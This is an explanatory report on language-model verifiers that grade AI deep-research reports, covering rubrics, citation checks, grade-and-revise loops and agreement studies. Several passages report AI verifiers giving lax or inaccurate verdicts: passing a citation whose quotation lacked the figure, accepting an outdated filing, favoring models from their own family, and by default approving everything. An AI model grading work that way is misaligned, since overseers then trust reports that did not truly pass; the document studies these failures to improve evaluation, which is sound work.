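# What a language-model verifier can establish: completeness and sourcing versus factual accuracy

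## What is a language-model verifier, and what is it asked to check?

A language-model verifier, also called a judge or a grader, is a language model that checks another model's output and returns a verdict. Developers use verifiers to compare models, to produce scores for training, and to check work before a person sees it. Here, the work being checked is a research report, a long text with citations that an AI agent writes after searching many sources.

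An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks drawn from real requests to the search company Perplexity, includes a question about the market for industrial robots in Saudi Arabia. To answer a question like this, an agent splits it into parts, runs searches, opens pages, searches again based on what it found, and writes up the result. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer such agents under the name "deep research".

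The reports are long. Over 144 test cases in *DRBench Pro* (2026), reports averaged about 5,300 words from OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, 4,100 from Qwen's agent and 9,000 from Perplexity's. Asta, the institute Ai2's research assistant for scientists, writes only 1,500 to 4,000 words, but *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that its reports typically contain 74 to 78 in-text citations.

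Few readers have the time to check that many. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people with fact-checking tools spent an average of 24 minutes on a data-driven article and reached six verdicts each, or about four minutes per verdict. At that pace, checking an Asta report would take five hours. Scientific claims can take far longer. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that verifying a single claim can take hours and that one report may contain hundreds of claims. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 178 of the 203 peer reviewers surveyed named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ordinary users hovered over or clicked the references less than a quarter of the time on every platform, and they stayed satisfied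 even with a system whose references were less accurate.

So developers have another model do the checking. Microsoft has built such a step, called Critique, into Researcher, the research agent in Copilot. GPT drafts the report, and Claude reviews the draft before delivery to improve its structure and completeness.

### Completeness, sourcing and factual accuracy

Suppose a town council asks an agent for a report on an old footbridge that covers the year it opened, its builder, and the cost of its last repair. The report covers all three. It gives the opening year as 1911 and links to a local history page that gives the same year. But the bridge opened in 1913 because the works ran late, and the page's author had copied the planned date from an old newspaper.

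This report is complete because it addresses every point on the given list. The sentence about the opening is also well sourced, which means that each claim cites an existing source, and a reader of that source would agree that it states or implies the claim. But the sentence is not factually accurate, which would require its claim to be true at the date in question, regardless of what any source states.

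A report can also be incomplete or poorly sourced even when its claims are true. If the agent had left out the repair cost, the report would have been incomplete, though every remaining sentence could have been true and well sourced. If it had written 1913 and linked to a page that does not exist, the claim would have been true but unsourced. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of agents on investment research, describes a real report that gave the correct price of $35 billion for Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys but cited a page that, according to a web archive, never existed. Another report in the same test stated that the UK competition authority closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but cited the authority's own case page, which gives 3 November. A reader can catch that mistake by opening the cited page, whereas the page about the footbridge would only confirm the wrong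 year.

The distinction is easier to test for agents that take actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, which can be tested by checking whether a reservation exists in the database. Most sentences in a research report can't be checked against a database in this way, so the verifier has to work from text.

### What a verifier receives and returns

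A verifier works from a prompt. The developer puts into it some instructions, the original question, the report, and a rubric, which is the written list of criteria. Zhong and colleagues use about 39 criteria per task and submit them one at a time. One sample criterion reads "States Q4 2023 base margin 17.2%". The verifier answers MET or UNMET and adds a short explanation. Each criterion has a weight, and some describe errors and have negative weights, down to −500 for dangerous medical recommendations. The score is

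(sum of the weights of all MET criteria) ÷ (sum of all positive weights),

with results below 0 or above 100% cut off at those limits.

About half of the criteria come under the heading "factual accuracy". Zhong and colleagues tell the verifier that its verdict has "nothing to do with quality or correctness", only with whether the thing described is present in the report. Elsewhere in the same prompt they ask it to confirm that factual claims are accurate, but they give it no source or search tool for doing so. It can only compare the report with the figure in the rubric. If the rubric has 17.2% and the true margin was 17.4%, a report that gives the true margin fails. Most of the rubric figures are presumably right, because experts drafted the rubrics with a model's help and other experts reviewed them. The verifier relies on that work and does not check the figures itself.

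Other designs allow more than two answers. In *Thomson* (2026), the verifier marks each rubric item as addressed, partially addressed, not addressed or contradicted. Anthropic recommends an "Unknown" option for cases where the verifier lacks the information to decide, and a separate verifier call for each dimension of quality. Scores also depend on the model used as the verifier. Zhong and colleagues had three models grade the same reports by the same rubrics, and the top-ranked agent scored 70.5% under Gemini-3-Pro, 50.4% under GPT-5.2 and 75.5% under Sonnet-4.5. The four best systems ranked in the same order under all three, so the scores were of some use for ranking, but an absolute score means little unless the verifier is named.

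### Four set-ups

What a verifier can establish depends mostly on the evidence available to it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic case as ŷ = J(x, C), where the verifier J maps the work x and the supplied context C to a verdict ŷ. Without tools, the verifier's only evidence is x, C and whatever the model retained from training.

| The verifier gets the rubric and | It compares | Question it can answer |
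|---|---|---|
| the report only | the report with the rubric | Does the report address the listed points? |
| the report and a reference answer | the report with an answer someone supplied as correct | Does the report contain that answer? |
| the report and its cited sources | each claim with the page behind it | Does the source support the claim? |
| the report and search tools | each claim with whatever pages it finds | Do other sources agree with the claim? |

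A verifier given only the report to check must rely on its training for any question the rubric leaves open. You et al. give the example of a drug dose that has to match current prescribing information. If the verifier's training data lack the current figure, it can't get the figure from the prompt. A verifier may also mark down a valid approach because its training didn't cover it.

With a reference answer, a verifier can check a report's accuracy on one point at a time. *ToolSmith* (2026) gives the verifier a question, its correct answer and the report, and has it check whether the answer appears anywhere in the report, in a paragraph or a table. A report of several thousand words can therefore pass on the basis of a single sentence, regardless of what the rest contains. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) goes further by instructing the verifier not to use outside knowledge, so the verifier must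 treat the reference answer as correct.

*From Text to Voice* (2026) compares verdicts on the same outputs with and without a reference answer, on a task where models had to issue the right software command. All three models tested scored higher without the reference. The paper attributes this to verifiers penalizing harmless deviations from the reference. Verifiers may also overlook real errors when they have no reference, and a comparison of average scores cannot distinguish the two effects. Reference answers exist mainly for test questions, and the council that ordered the report on the bridge's history had none to check it against.

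Cited sources are available for real questions too. *Thomson* uses a second check, separate from the rubric, in which the system tries to fetch the sources cited in the same paragraph as a claim, and a verifier decides whether their text entails the claim. The rubric gives a result for completeness, and the second check gives a separate result for sourcing. Some pages can't be fetched, most often because a website blocks automated readers.

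A verifier with search tools can look beyond the report's own citations. The verifier in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) opens the cited pages first and searches further only if it needs to. Such a verifier might find a page that gives 1913 for the footbridge, or three more pages that copied the 1911 date.

### The grade-and-revise loop

A verdict can also go back to the agent as an instruction to try again. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) presents a feature called Outcomes that automates this. The developer writes a task description for the agent and a rubric for the verifier. After the agent produces a draft, the platform starts a verifier in a separate context window (the text a model has available when it produces an answer). This window contains the rubric and gives access to the draft, but includes none of the agent's reasoning. The verifier returns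 a verdict on each criterion and explains each failure. The agent then revises the draft, and a fresh verifier checks all of it again.

The loop stops when every criterion passes or after a maximum number of rounds, which is three by default and can be set as high as twenty, according to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*. If the loop reaches the maximum without a pass, the session still ends, and the developer is left with a file that the verifier had last sent back for revision. A developer who checks only that the session ended, and not the result it reports, won't notice that the file didn't pass.

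Nowicki and Bhat (2026) argue in *Outcomes*, Anthropic's guide to the feature, that an agent given the rubric in its own instructions would still be grading its own work. It would not reopen a page it had already cited, or notice that a remembered quotation differs slightly from the one on the page. A separate verifier doesn't share the agent's context, so it has to open the page to check. But only the context window is separate by default. The verifier is the same model as the agent and has the same tools, whereas Microsoft's Critique pairs models from two companies.

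The result then depends heavily on how the rubric is worded. Nowicki and Bhat warn that by default a verifier "approves everything". If a criterion requires only that the report cover a topic, the verifier can pass the report after finding a paragraph on that topic, without opening a source. They recommend criteria that require evidence, such as a specific figure or a fetched page, and they follow this advice in their example, a brief on electric-vehicle charging.

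Anthropic reports that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. It also reports that Outcomes improved the quality of generated Word files by 8.4% and PowerPoint files by 10.1%. The announcement gives no figure for the factual accuracy of reports.

### Counting a verifier's errors

A verifier makes a false pass when it accepts something that fails the criterion, and a false alarm when it rejects something that meets it. Counting either error requires gold labels, which are the answers that the people testing the verifier treat as correct. The following invented counts are for 200 cited claims judged by the criterion "the source supports the claim".

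| Gold label | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 150 | 10 (false alarms) | 160 |
| Not supported | 12 (false passes) | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the verifier's rejections that are right, here 28 of 38 (74%). Recall is the share of the faulty claims that it rejects, here 28 of 40 (70%). Some papers compute both for passes instead, which gives the same verifier higher figures: 150 of its 162 passes are right (93%), and it passes 150 of the 160 supported claims (94%), so readers need to know which version a paper uses. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89% here, but a verifier that passed every claim would get 80% with zero recall on faulty claims.

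The share of passed claims that are faulty matters to someone reading a verified report. Here, 12 of the 162 passed claims are faulty, or about 7%. This share depends on the agent as well as on the verifier. If half of the 200 claims had been unsupported and the verifier had erred at the same rates, about 30 of 124 passed claims would be faulty, or 24%.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one figure, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 can hide whether a verifier is too strict or too lax. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight verifiers from three model families against gold labels on 1,248 citation decisions. Verifiers with comparable F1 differed substantially in their rates of false positives and false negatives, so a team that chose by F1 alone could end up with either kind. The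 gold labels record whether a source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. By that standard, a verifier is correct to accept 1911 as the year the footbridge opened.

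## What follows from a pass, and what does not?

A verifier's pass covers only the checks the developer asked for. For a cited claim, those checks run from finding the sentence in the report to judging whether the source supports it. They don't cover whether the source is a suitable one for the date or whether the claim is true. The table applies all of these questions to the claim that the footbridge opened in 1911, assuming the report quotes the history page.

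| Proposition | How a verifier can check it | The 1911 claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is present in the report | Read the report | Holds |
| It has a citation | Read the report | Holds |
| The link opens the source | Fetch the address | Holds |
| The quoted words appear in the source | Search the page for them | Holds |
| Those words support the claim | Compare the words with the claim | Holds |
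| The source is right for the date in question | Look for anything later that changes the answer | Holds, since an opening year doesn't change |
| The claim is true | No check of the report against the page can settle it | Fails, because the bridge opened in 1913 |

A verifier needs only the report and the cited page to check completeness and sourcing, including whether the page supports the claim. Ordinary software could do most of this, since a program can fetch an address and search a page for a string of words. Deciding whether those words support the claim takes judgment, and verifiers sometimes get it wrong.

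A source can support a false claim. For example, a report might say that a bridge opened in 1911 and quote a history page that gives that year, when the bridge actually opened in 1913. A verifier that works only from the report, the page and the quotation can't tell that the date is wrong, because all three would read the same if the bridge had opened in 1911.

A source's support for a claim is still evidence that the claim is true. Opening years on local history pages are usually right, so a page that gives 1911 as the opening year makes that year more likely to be correct. How much more likely depends on how often such pages are right, which a verifier can't measure by comparing the report with the page.

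A claim can also be false because its source is out of date. Suppose the report states that the footbridge is closed for repairs and cites a notice the council posted in March. The bridge reopened in June, and the agent wrote its report in September. The link opens, the words match and they support the sentence, but the sentence is false. A date on the notice would help, but the verifier would still have to look elsewhere to find out whether the council posted a later one.

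A source's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is still valid. *Thomson* points out that in law some very old precedents still bind, while later rulings have superseded others. Its tests include cases in which the model must recognize that a court has overruled a cited precedent. An overruled judgment contains the same words as before, so a quotation from it still matches. A claim with an old source can also be true. If the bridge were still closed in September, the March notice would be a weak source for a correct sentence.

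### The words "according to"

One widely used definition of sourcing has this limit built in. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, count a sentence as attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree with it after "according to the source" is added to the front. The reader must also be able to understand the sentence on its own, given the time at which it is meant to hold, because a sentence like "The bridge is closed" makes a different claim in March than in September.

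Suppose a history page wrongly says that a footbridge opened in 1911. A support check tests the sentence "According to the history page, the footbridge opened in 1911", which is true. But a report would usually just say "The footbridge opened in 1911", which is false. Writers have good reason to leave out the attribution, since few people would want to read a report that repeated it before every claim. But the reader then gets a stronger statement than the one the verifier checked.

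The definition makes a test set easier to build, because a person can label a sentence as supported or unsupported using only the sentence and the page. To label it as true or false, they would have to find out when the bridge opened.

### What published evaluations call factual accuracy

Many evaluations report a score for "factual accuracy" or "factuality", but the scores measure different things. *Thomson* calls the result of the sourcing check "factuality". Each claim scores 1 if its cited sources entail it, 0.5 if they partly entail it and 0 if they don't, and the report's score is the average. Models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim, so a later, unsupported claim also gets credit if a verifier finds that it follows from claims that have already passed.

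By this measure, a report that gives 1911 and cites the history page gets full credit for the claim, while one that gives 1913 without a source gets none. *Thomson* also uses "factuality" in a second sense, for a group of general tests that includes SimpleQA, which compares short answers with stored correct ones.

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tests models on questions about single scientific papers. It scores factual accuracy from 1 to 5, based on whether an answer's claims are consistent with an expected answer that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in advance. Eight models answered the same 100 questions, and their factual-accuracy scores ranged only from 4.745 to 5.000. A separate program searched each paper for the passages the models had quoted, allowing for stray hyphens and spaces from PDF conversion, and found between 70% and 84.5% of them, depending on the model. A model could therefore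 score close to 5 for factual accuracy even when the program failed to find a fifth of its quotations.

Imran and Solanky conclude that current models really are accurate on questions of this kind. They may be right, but the only perfect score went to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also wrote the expected answers, and a Gemini model did the grading. Imran and Solanky acknowledge that a grader may favor models from its own family. A flawless expected answer still only reflects what the paper says, so a model that correctly repeats the paper's sample size gets full marks even if the researchers miscounted.

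*Deep FinResearch Bench* reports factuality rates that are the shares of claims supported by their own citations: 86.0% for OpenAI's agent, 75.6% for Perplexity's, 69.6% for Gemini's and 53.2% for Grok's. In the experiments, a model compares each claim with the text of the page that the report links to. Another model uses web search only to retrieve the cited source when the first attempt to extract its text fails. A claim that doesn't appear in its citations counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The paper defines the rate more broadly, as the proportion of claims that "can be externally verified", and its outline of the method has a model with web access verify each claim independently. Someone who read only the definition could therefore take 86.0% for the share of claims that outside evidence confirms.

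Verifier scores are sometimes labeled "factual accuracy" without a definition. Anthropic described its multi-agent research system in June 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, Anthropic uses a model as a judge to score the output for factual accuracy, source quality and tool use. A reader can't tell from that list what the judge compares the claims with.

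| Evaluation | What the score compares a claim with | A false claim gets credit when |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson*, research reports | The cited sources | The source is wrong or out of date |
| Imran and Solanky | An answer that Gemini wrote from the paper | The paper or the expected answer is wrong |
| Zhong and colleagues | The figures in the rubric | The rubric is wrong or out of date |
| *Deep FinResearch Bench*, as defined | Outside evidence | The outside evidence is wrong |
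| *Deep FinResearch Bench*, as measured | The cited sources | The source is wrong or out of date |

### A brief on electric-vehicle charging

The example in Nowicki and Bhat's guide to Outcomes allows a closer look, because they publish the rubric, the verdicts and the final list of sources. They asked an agent for a one-page brief on the economics of public fast charging in the United States. The rubric has seven coverage items:

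- a dollar range for the cost of installing a charger or station
- a figure for demand charges, the fees that utilities base on a customer's peak power draw
- the level of use at which a station breaks even
- a named public subsidy program
- the net profit or loss of a named charging operator
- a source which argues that the economics are poor
- the split between hardware and other costs

The item on the operator is the strictest. The figure must come from the company's "most recent 10-K or 10-Q", the annual and quarterly reports that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The brief must cite the filing itself, not a press release or news article.

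The agent could cite at most six sources and had to copy a quotation of up to 25 words from each. For every source listed, the verifier then checked whether the address opened a readable page, whether the quotation appeared there exactly, and whether the quotation supported the claim that cited it. The verifier could not substitute a copy of the page from another site. Nowicki and Bhat allowed up to five rounds, and the brief passed in the third, after just under 13 minutes.

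| Round | Coverage items met | Citations passed | Reason for sending the brief back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 6 | No figure for demand charges; the operator's loss came from a news site |
| 2 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | The operator's loss came from a press release |
| 3 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | None |

The second rejection caught a mistake that a hurried person might have missed. The agent had found a document on the SEC's website, but it was an earnings press release that the company had attached to another filing. The verifier identified it as a press release and sent the brief back. The agent then found the annual report of EVgo, a US charging company, and cited it for the company's 2024 net loss of $126.7 million.

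### Checking the brief after it passed

The quotation cited for EVgo's loss is only a table heading. It names the statement of operations, gives the unit as thousands of dollars and lists the years 2024 and 2023, but it contains no loss figure. The rubric requires the verifier to mark a citation as unsupported unless the quoted passage backs the claim, so the verifier was wrong to pass this one. The loss figure is nonetheless correct, and EVgo's next annual report repeats it.

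Several other figures in the brief appear in none of the six quotations. The final verdict mentions demand charges of $20 per kilowatt, a breakeven point of 20% utilization and a federal tax credit known as Section 30C. The only quotation about demand charges is a warning that waiving them would shift costs to other customers. The rubric has the verifier check each entry in the source list, but an agent can use one entry for several claims. "Six of six" therefore counts sources, and the verifier checked only one short passage from each. Some of the other figures probably appear on the cited pages. For example, after the first draft, the verifier noted that McKinsey's article gives the $20 figure in a footnote. But a pass on one quotation from an article doesn't cover everything else a brief takes from it.

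The loss was also out of date. The run started at 01:10 UTC on 6 May 2026, according to the log. EVgo had filed its *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), which covers 2025, with the SEC on 9 March, eight weeks earlier. The report gives a net loss of $95.4 million for 2025, compared with $126.7 million for 2024. The brief didn't use the most recent filing, so it failed the coverage item as written, but the verifier passed it.

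The earlier verdicts show no sign that the verifier considered the date. The first draft used a loss from the first quarter of 2024, and the verifier objected only to the news site. When it restated the requirement in the second round, it left out the words "most recent". EVgo's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of that year, which reports a net loss of $37.0 million, is even newer. But it is dated 5 May, and the run began when it was still the evening of 5 May in the United States, so the agent may not have been able to find it, whereas the annual report had been available for weeks.

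Between 2024 and 2025, EVgo's net loss fell by a quarter, its revenue rose by 50% and its gross margin rose from 11.4% to 21.0%. Part of the improvement was a one-off, since $25.9 million of the 2025 revenue came from closing out a contract with a fleet customer. Even so, a reader who had only the 2024 loss would think the company was further from breaking even than it was.

The tax credit was also about to expire. EVgo gives 30 June 2026 as the end date for charging equipment, eight weeks after the run. The rubric requires only the name of a subsidy program, so a brief could pass without mentioning the end date.

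The brief's skeptical source is much older. Its quotation begins "Today's economics" and ends with the finding that "nearly all DCFC (direct-current fast charging) scenarios lose money". The brief took it from a Utility Dive news article quoting two researchers at the Great Plains Institute. Their study, *Overcoming Barriers to Expanding Fast Charging Infrastructure in the Midcontinent Region* (McFarlane, Prorok and colleagues, 2019), dates from July 2019, so "today" was almost seven years before the run. The study covers electricity rates along one highway corridor from Minnesota to Michigan, whereas the brief covers the whole country.

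The quoted sentence was also missing an exception. In the Great Plains Institute's summary, it continues "except for a single charger at the lowest 50 kW power level". Some of those chargers could break even with two to five customers a day. Utility Dive ended its quotation before the exception, although it mentions elsewhere in the article that a single 50-kilowatt charger can break even. The brief's quotation matches the article exactly, so it passed. The verifier would have had to open the institute's page to find the missing words, and the rubric didn't require that.

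The brief deserved its pass on this item under the rubric, which asks for a source with a skeptical argument and sets no limit on the source's age. The finding may still hold. According to the verifier's summary, the brief compares the 20% breakeven point with a national average utilization of 7.5%. But the quotation is evidence about one corridor in 2019, and the reader can't tell that from the word "today".

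One run isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and Nowicki and Bhat note that anyone who repeats it will probably get different results. In this run, the brief passed despite a true claim with an inadequate quotation and an exact quotation that was years out of date.

### From a pass to a probability

Three quantities determine how likely a passed claim is to be true:

- s is the chance that the source really supports a claim that the verifier passed.
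- r is the chance that a supported claim is true.
- u is the chance that an unsupported claim is true.

A passed claim is either supported or unsupported, so the probability that it is true is the sum of two parts:

P(true given pass) = P(supported given pass) × P(true given supported and pass) + P(unsupported given pass) × P(true given unsupported and pass)

The formula becomes simpler if a pass adds nothing once support is known. On that assumption, supported claims that passed are true as often as supported claims in general, and the same goes for unsupported ones. The result is

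P(true given pass) = s·r + (1 − s)·u.

Let r be the share of supported claims that are true, and u the share of unsupported claims that are true. The footbridge claim is supported but false, so it falls in the 1 − r share. "True" here means true at the date in question, so out-of-date sources also lower r. The price given for Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys was correct, but it was cited to a page that never existed, so it counts toward u.

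With the invented values s = 0.86, r = 0.95 and u = 0.5, the probability that a claim is true is 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.887. If a report contains 20 such claims and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.887^20, or about 9%. On average, between two and three of the 20 would be false.

| s | r | u | Chance that a passed claim is true | Chance that 20 independent claims are all true |
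|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 88.7% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 95.0% | 36% |
| 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 92.1% | 19% |
| 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 94.3% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 99.0% | 82% |

If the support check were perfect, s would be 1 and the probability would equal r, which is 95% with these sources. Better support checking therefore can't raise the probability above 95%. To raise r, the agent would have to read better sources. At the starting values, raising s by one percentage point adds 0.45 points to the probability, while raising r by one point adds 0.86.

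The value of u matters because raising s improves accuracy only to the extent that r is larger than u. If 90% of the agent's unsupported claims are true, perhaps because they are well-known facts with careless citations, passing a support check is only weak evidence that a claim is true. It is much stronger evidence if most of the unsupported claims are invented. People can estimate s by reading the claims and the sources, but to estimate r and u they have to find out which claims are true.

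The assumption about passes can fail. A verifier may reject a supported claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. If what the model learned is correct, the supported claims that pass will be true at a rate higher than r. The verifier may also wrongly pass unsupported claims mainly when they sound plausible, and these may be true more often than other unsupported claims. In either case, the formula's estimate is too low. If what the model learned is out of date, the verifier may instead reject correct claims about recent events, and the estimate is too high.

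Claims in a real report are also unlikely to be independent, because several often rest on the same page. If that page is wrong, they may all be false. This clustering raises the chance that all 20 claims are true above 9%, and the chance would reach 88.7% in the extreme case where the claims were either all true or all false. In that case, the average number of false claims would still be about 2.3, but most reports would have none and about one in nine would have 20.

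## How well can a verifier tell whether a report is complete?

A verifier can find omissions only by comparing the report with a list of what it should contain. Checking the report's claims one by one won't reveal them, because an omitted point has no sentence to check. The verifier's verdict on completeness can therefore be no more reliable than the list.

### From a list of criteria to a score

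In *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three people worked on each question's rubric. One drafted the question and its criteria, another reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The contributors wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 questions without a model's help. They all had strong science or engineering backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in the topic of each question.

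Zhong and colleagues recruited 26 specialists, including doctors and lawyers, who drafted their criteria with a model. The team then tested Perplexity's own agent against each rubric. If the agent scored above 90%, they returned the task to its author as too easy, which happened to about 45% of tasks. A middling score on these rubrics therefore partly reflects how hard the team meant them to be.

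The verifier then goes through the criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source program for rubric scoring, submits each criterion in a separate call so that a good overall impression doesn't influence the verdict. A negative criterion is "met" if the report makes the error, but not if it mentions the error only to warn against it.

The score is again the total weight of the criteria that the report meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Sharma and colleagues also count half the weight of a criterion that the report partly meets. Their weights run from −5 to 5, and they give a 4 or 5 to criteria that a report must meet to be adequate.

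Rao and Callison-Burch demonstrate their program with a five-criterion rubric for an essay on the Industrial Revolution. The weights below are theirs, but the verdicts on the two essays are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Essay with an error | Essay that omits the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | +30 | Met | Met |
| Effects | +30 | Met | Unmet |
| Structure | +12 | Met | Met |
| Britain | +8 | Met | Met |
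| Errors | −15 | Met | Unmet |
| Score | | 65 ÷ 80 = 81% | 50 ÷ 80 = 63% |

The essay with the error scores much higher. It would score lower only if the penalty for errors were above 30, so whoever sets the weights decides how much inaccuracy extra coverage can offset.

Many rubrics have hardly any penalties for factual errors. In Zhong and colleagues' test, the average task has 20.1 criteria that reward a correct fact and only 0.4 that penalize a factual error. A report that gets a listed figure wrong therefore usually scores the same as one that leaves it out, so an agent that is unsure of a figure usually doesn't lower its score by guessing.

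### Three kinds of criterion

Whether a rubric tests accuracy depends on how its author words the criteria. Suppose the footbridge report says the bridge opened in 1911, but it opened in 1913.

| Kind of criterion | Example | Verdict on the report |
|---|---|---|
| A topic is mentioned | Discusses the opening of the bridge | Met |
| A figure of a given type appears | Gives the year in which the bridge opened | Met |
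| A stated fact appears | States that the bridge opened in 1913 | Unmet |

Any passage about the opening meets the topic criterion, and any year meets the criterion that requires a figure. The verifier can catch a wrong year only by using the criterion that names 1913, because the person who wrote that criterion had already looked up the correct year. If that person had made a mistake, the verifier would apply the same error when checking the report.

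The verifier's instructions usually limit it to checking what the report contains. Sharma and colleagues tell it to use only what is explicitly present in the report, and *DRBench Pro* forbids outside knowledge. This makes the verdicts more consistent, since they don't depend on what a particular model remembers. But a high score on criteria that check for topics and figures is then no evidence that the figures are right.

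Even when a criterion includes the correct fact, a verifier can miss a contradictory error elsewhere in the report. A long report might give 1913 in its summary and 1911 in a later section. A verifier looking for the correct year may stop once it finds it, unless the rubric also has a negative criterion for the wrong year.

### Agreement with people

Sharma and colleagues had nine people grade 303 reports from three agents and compared their verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured agreement by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

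| Grading | Possible verdicts | Macro F1 against people |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Satisfied, not satisfied | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Three-level | Satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied | 0.53 to 0.57 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grading more discriminating. Some of the improvement from binary grading is automatic, however, because they got the binary verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes every disagreement between those two. Even so, the middle verdict is weak evidence for a developer who needs to know whether a point is half covered.

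The verifiers disagreed with the people slightly more often about how reports used references and synthesized information than about other matters. They disagreed less about mandatory criteria than about optional ones.

The wording of the criteria affected agreement more than the choice among the three verifiers did. Adding a few short examples to a criterion raised binary agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. When a model rewrote the criteria into sentences of about 100 words, agreement fell by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56. The longer versions contained details that the original criteria didn't require, so the verifier was probably grading against a stricter rubric than people had used.

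Splitting a rubric into separate criteria can itself cause errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on chemistry answers that university staff had graded, and it matched the human verdict in 661 of 819 decisions (81%). In another run, however, it matched on only 5 of 32 answers for a criterion that credited a partial explanation of a link between two kinds of energy. A separate criterion credited the full explanation. The highest score any student received leaves no room for credit on both, so the graders seem to have treated them as alternatives. A verifier given one criterion at a time lacks this information, so it may also credit a full explanation as a partial one.

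The same run included a criterion that nearly every student had met. The verifier matched the graders on it 93% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was 0, which means the agreement was no better than chance.

### Agreement between verifiers

Rao and Callison-Burch also ran two verifiers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 criteria. The verifiers graded the same reports from three agents and agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 600 verdicts, and in 452 of those Gemini accepted what Claude rejected. Nobody settled the disputed verdicts by hand, so the comparison can't show whether Gemini was too lenient or Claude too strict.

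| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Original ResearcherBench study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.2% | 81.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 62.0% | 77.1% | 70.3% |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | 44.1% |

Both verifiers ranked Google's agent above OpenAI's, but the difference was statistically significant only with Claude (p = 0.003, against 0.219 with Gemini). The original study, which used a different verifier, scored OpenAI's agent slightly higher. All three verifiers ranked Grok last. A buyer choosing between Google's and OpenAI's agents would therefore learn little from any one verifier's scores.

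Agreement was much weaker on single questions. The two verifiers ranked the three agents in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Averaging over many questions cancels out much of this noise, but someone who has commissioned only one report can't do that. The verifiers also disagreed more about criteria that require critical analysis (28% of verdicts) than about criteria in general (21%).

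Grading the same reports again with the same verifier doesn't show how much the scores depend on the choice of verifier. When Zhong and colleagues did this five times, the average scores varied by less than half a percentage point, but another verifier scored the top agent 20 points lower. The verifiers also ranked some of the lower-placed agents differently. Gemini 3 Pro put OpenAI's o3 agent 5.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 put it 9.3 points behind. Favoritism toward a model from the same company may explain some of this difference, but GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, also put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of o3, by 0.2 points.

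### Judging reports without the rubric

Developers often skip the rubric and ask a model which of several reports is best. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on this task in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. They collected different agents' reports on the same question and had verifiers score them by the rubrics of two existing tests, one of them ResearcherBench. Three people who had a PhD or were studying for one then ranked the reports. The three agreed at first in 63% of cases and in about 85% after discussion, and Liu and colleagues dropped the cases still in dispute.

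The result was 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in each set were within 10% of each other in length, so a model couldn't succeed by choosing the longest. The models had to pick or rank the reports, apparently without seeing the rubrics.

GPT-4.1 did best on pairs, choosing the higher-ranked report 92% of the time, though it had helped score some of the reports when Liu and colleagues were building the test. On sets of three, it found the best report only 60% of the time, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. No model put more than 61% of the sets of four in the right order. Changing the order of the reports shifted some results by up to 7 points. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

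When the models scored each report alone, their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 25 points, and one version of Qwen3 was right only 52.5% of the time. The models gave most reports an 80 or an 85, so many pairs tied, and ties counted as wrong answers. A single score of 85 from a verifier without a rubric is therefore weak evidence of how complete a report is.

Liu and colleagues manually examined 52 wrong judgments from 20 hard cases in which at least two of three models had made the wrong choice.

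| Cause of the wrong judgment | Number |
|---|---|
| The model judged by qualities that weren't in the rubric | 33 |
| The model's own knowledge was wrong or out of date | 4 |
| The model overlooked missing or doubtful sources | 4 |
| Length or layout swayed the model | 4 |
| Other, all with an empty explanation from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 |

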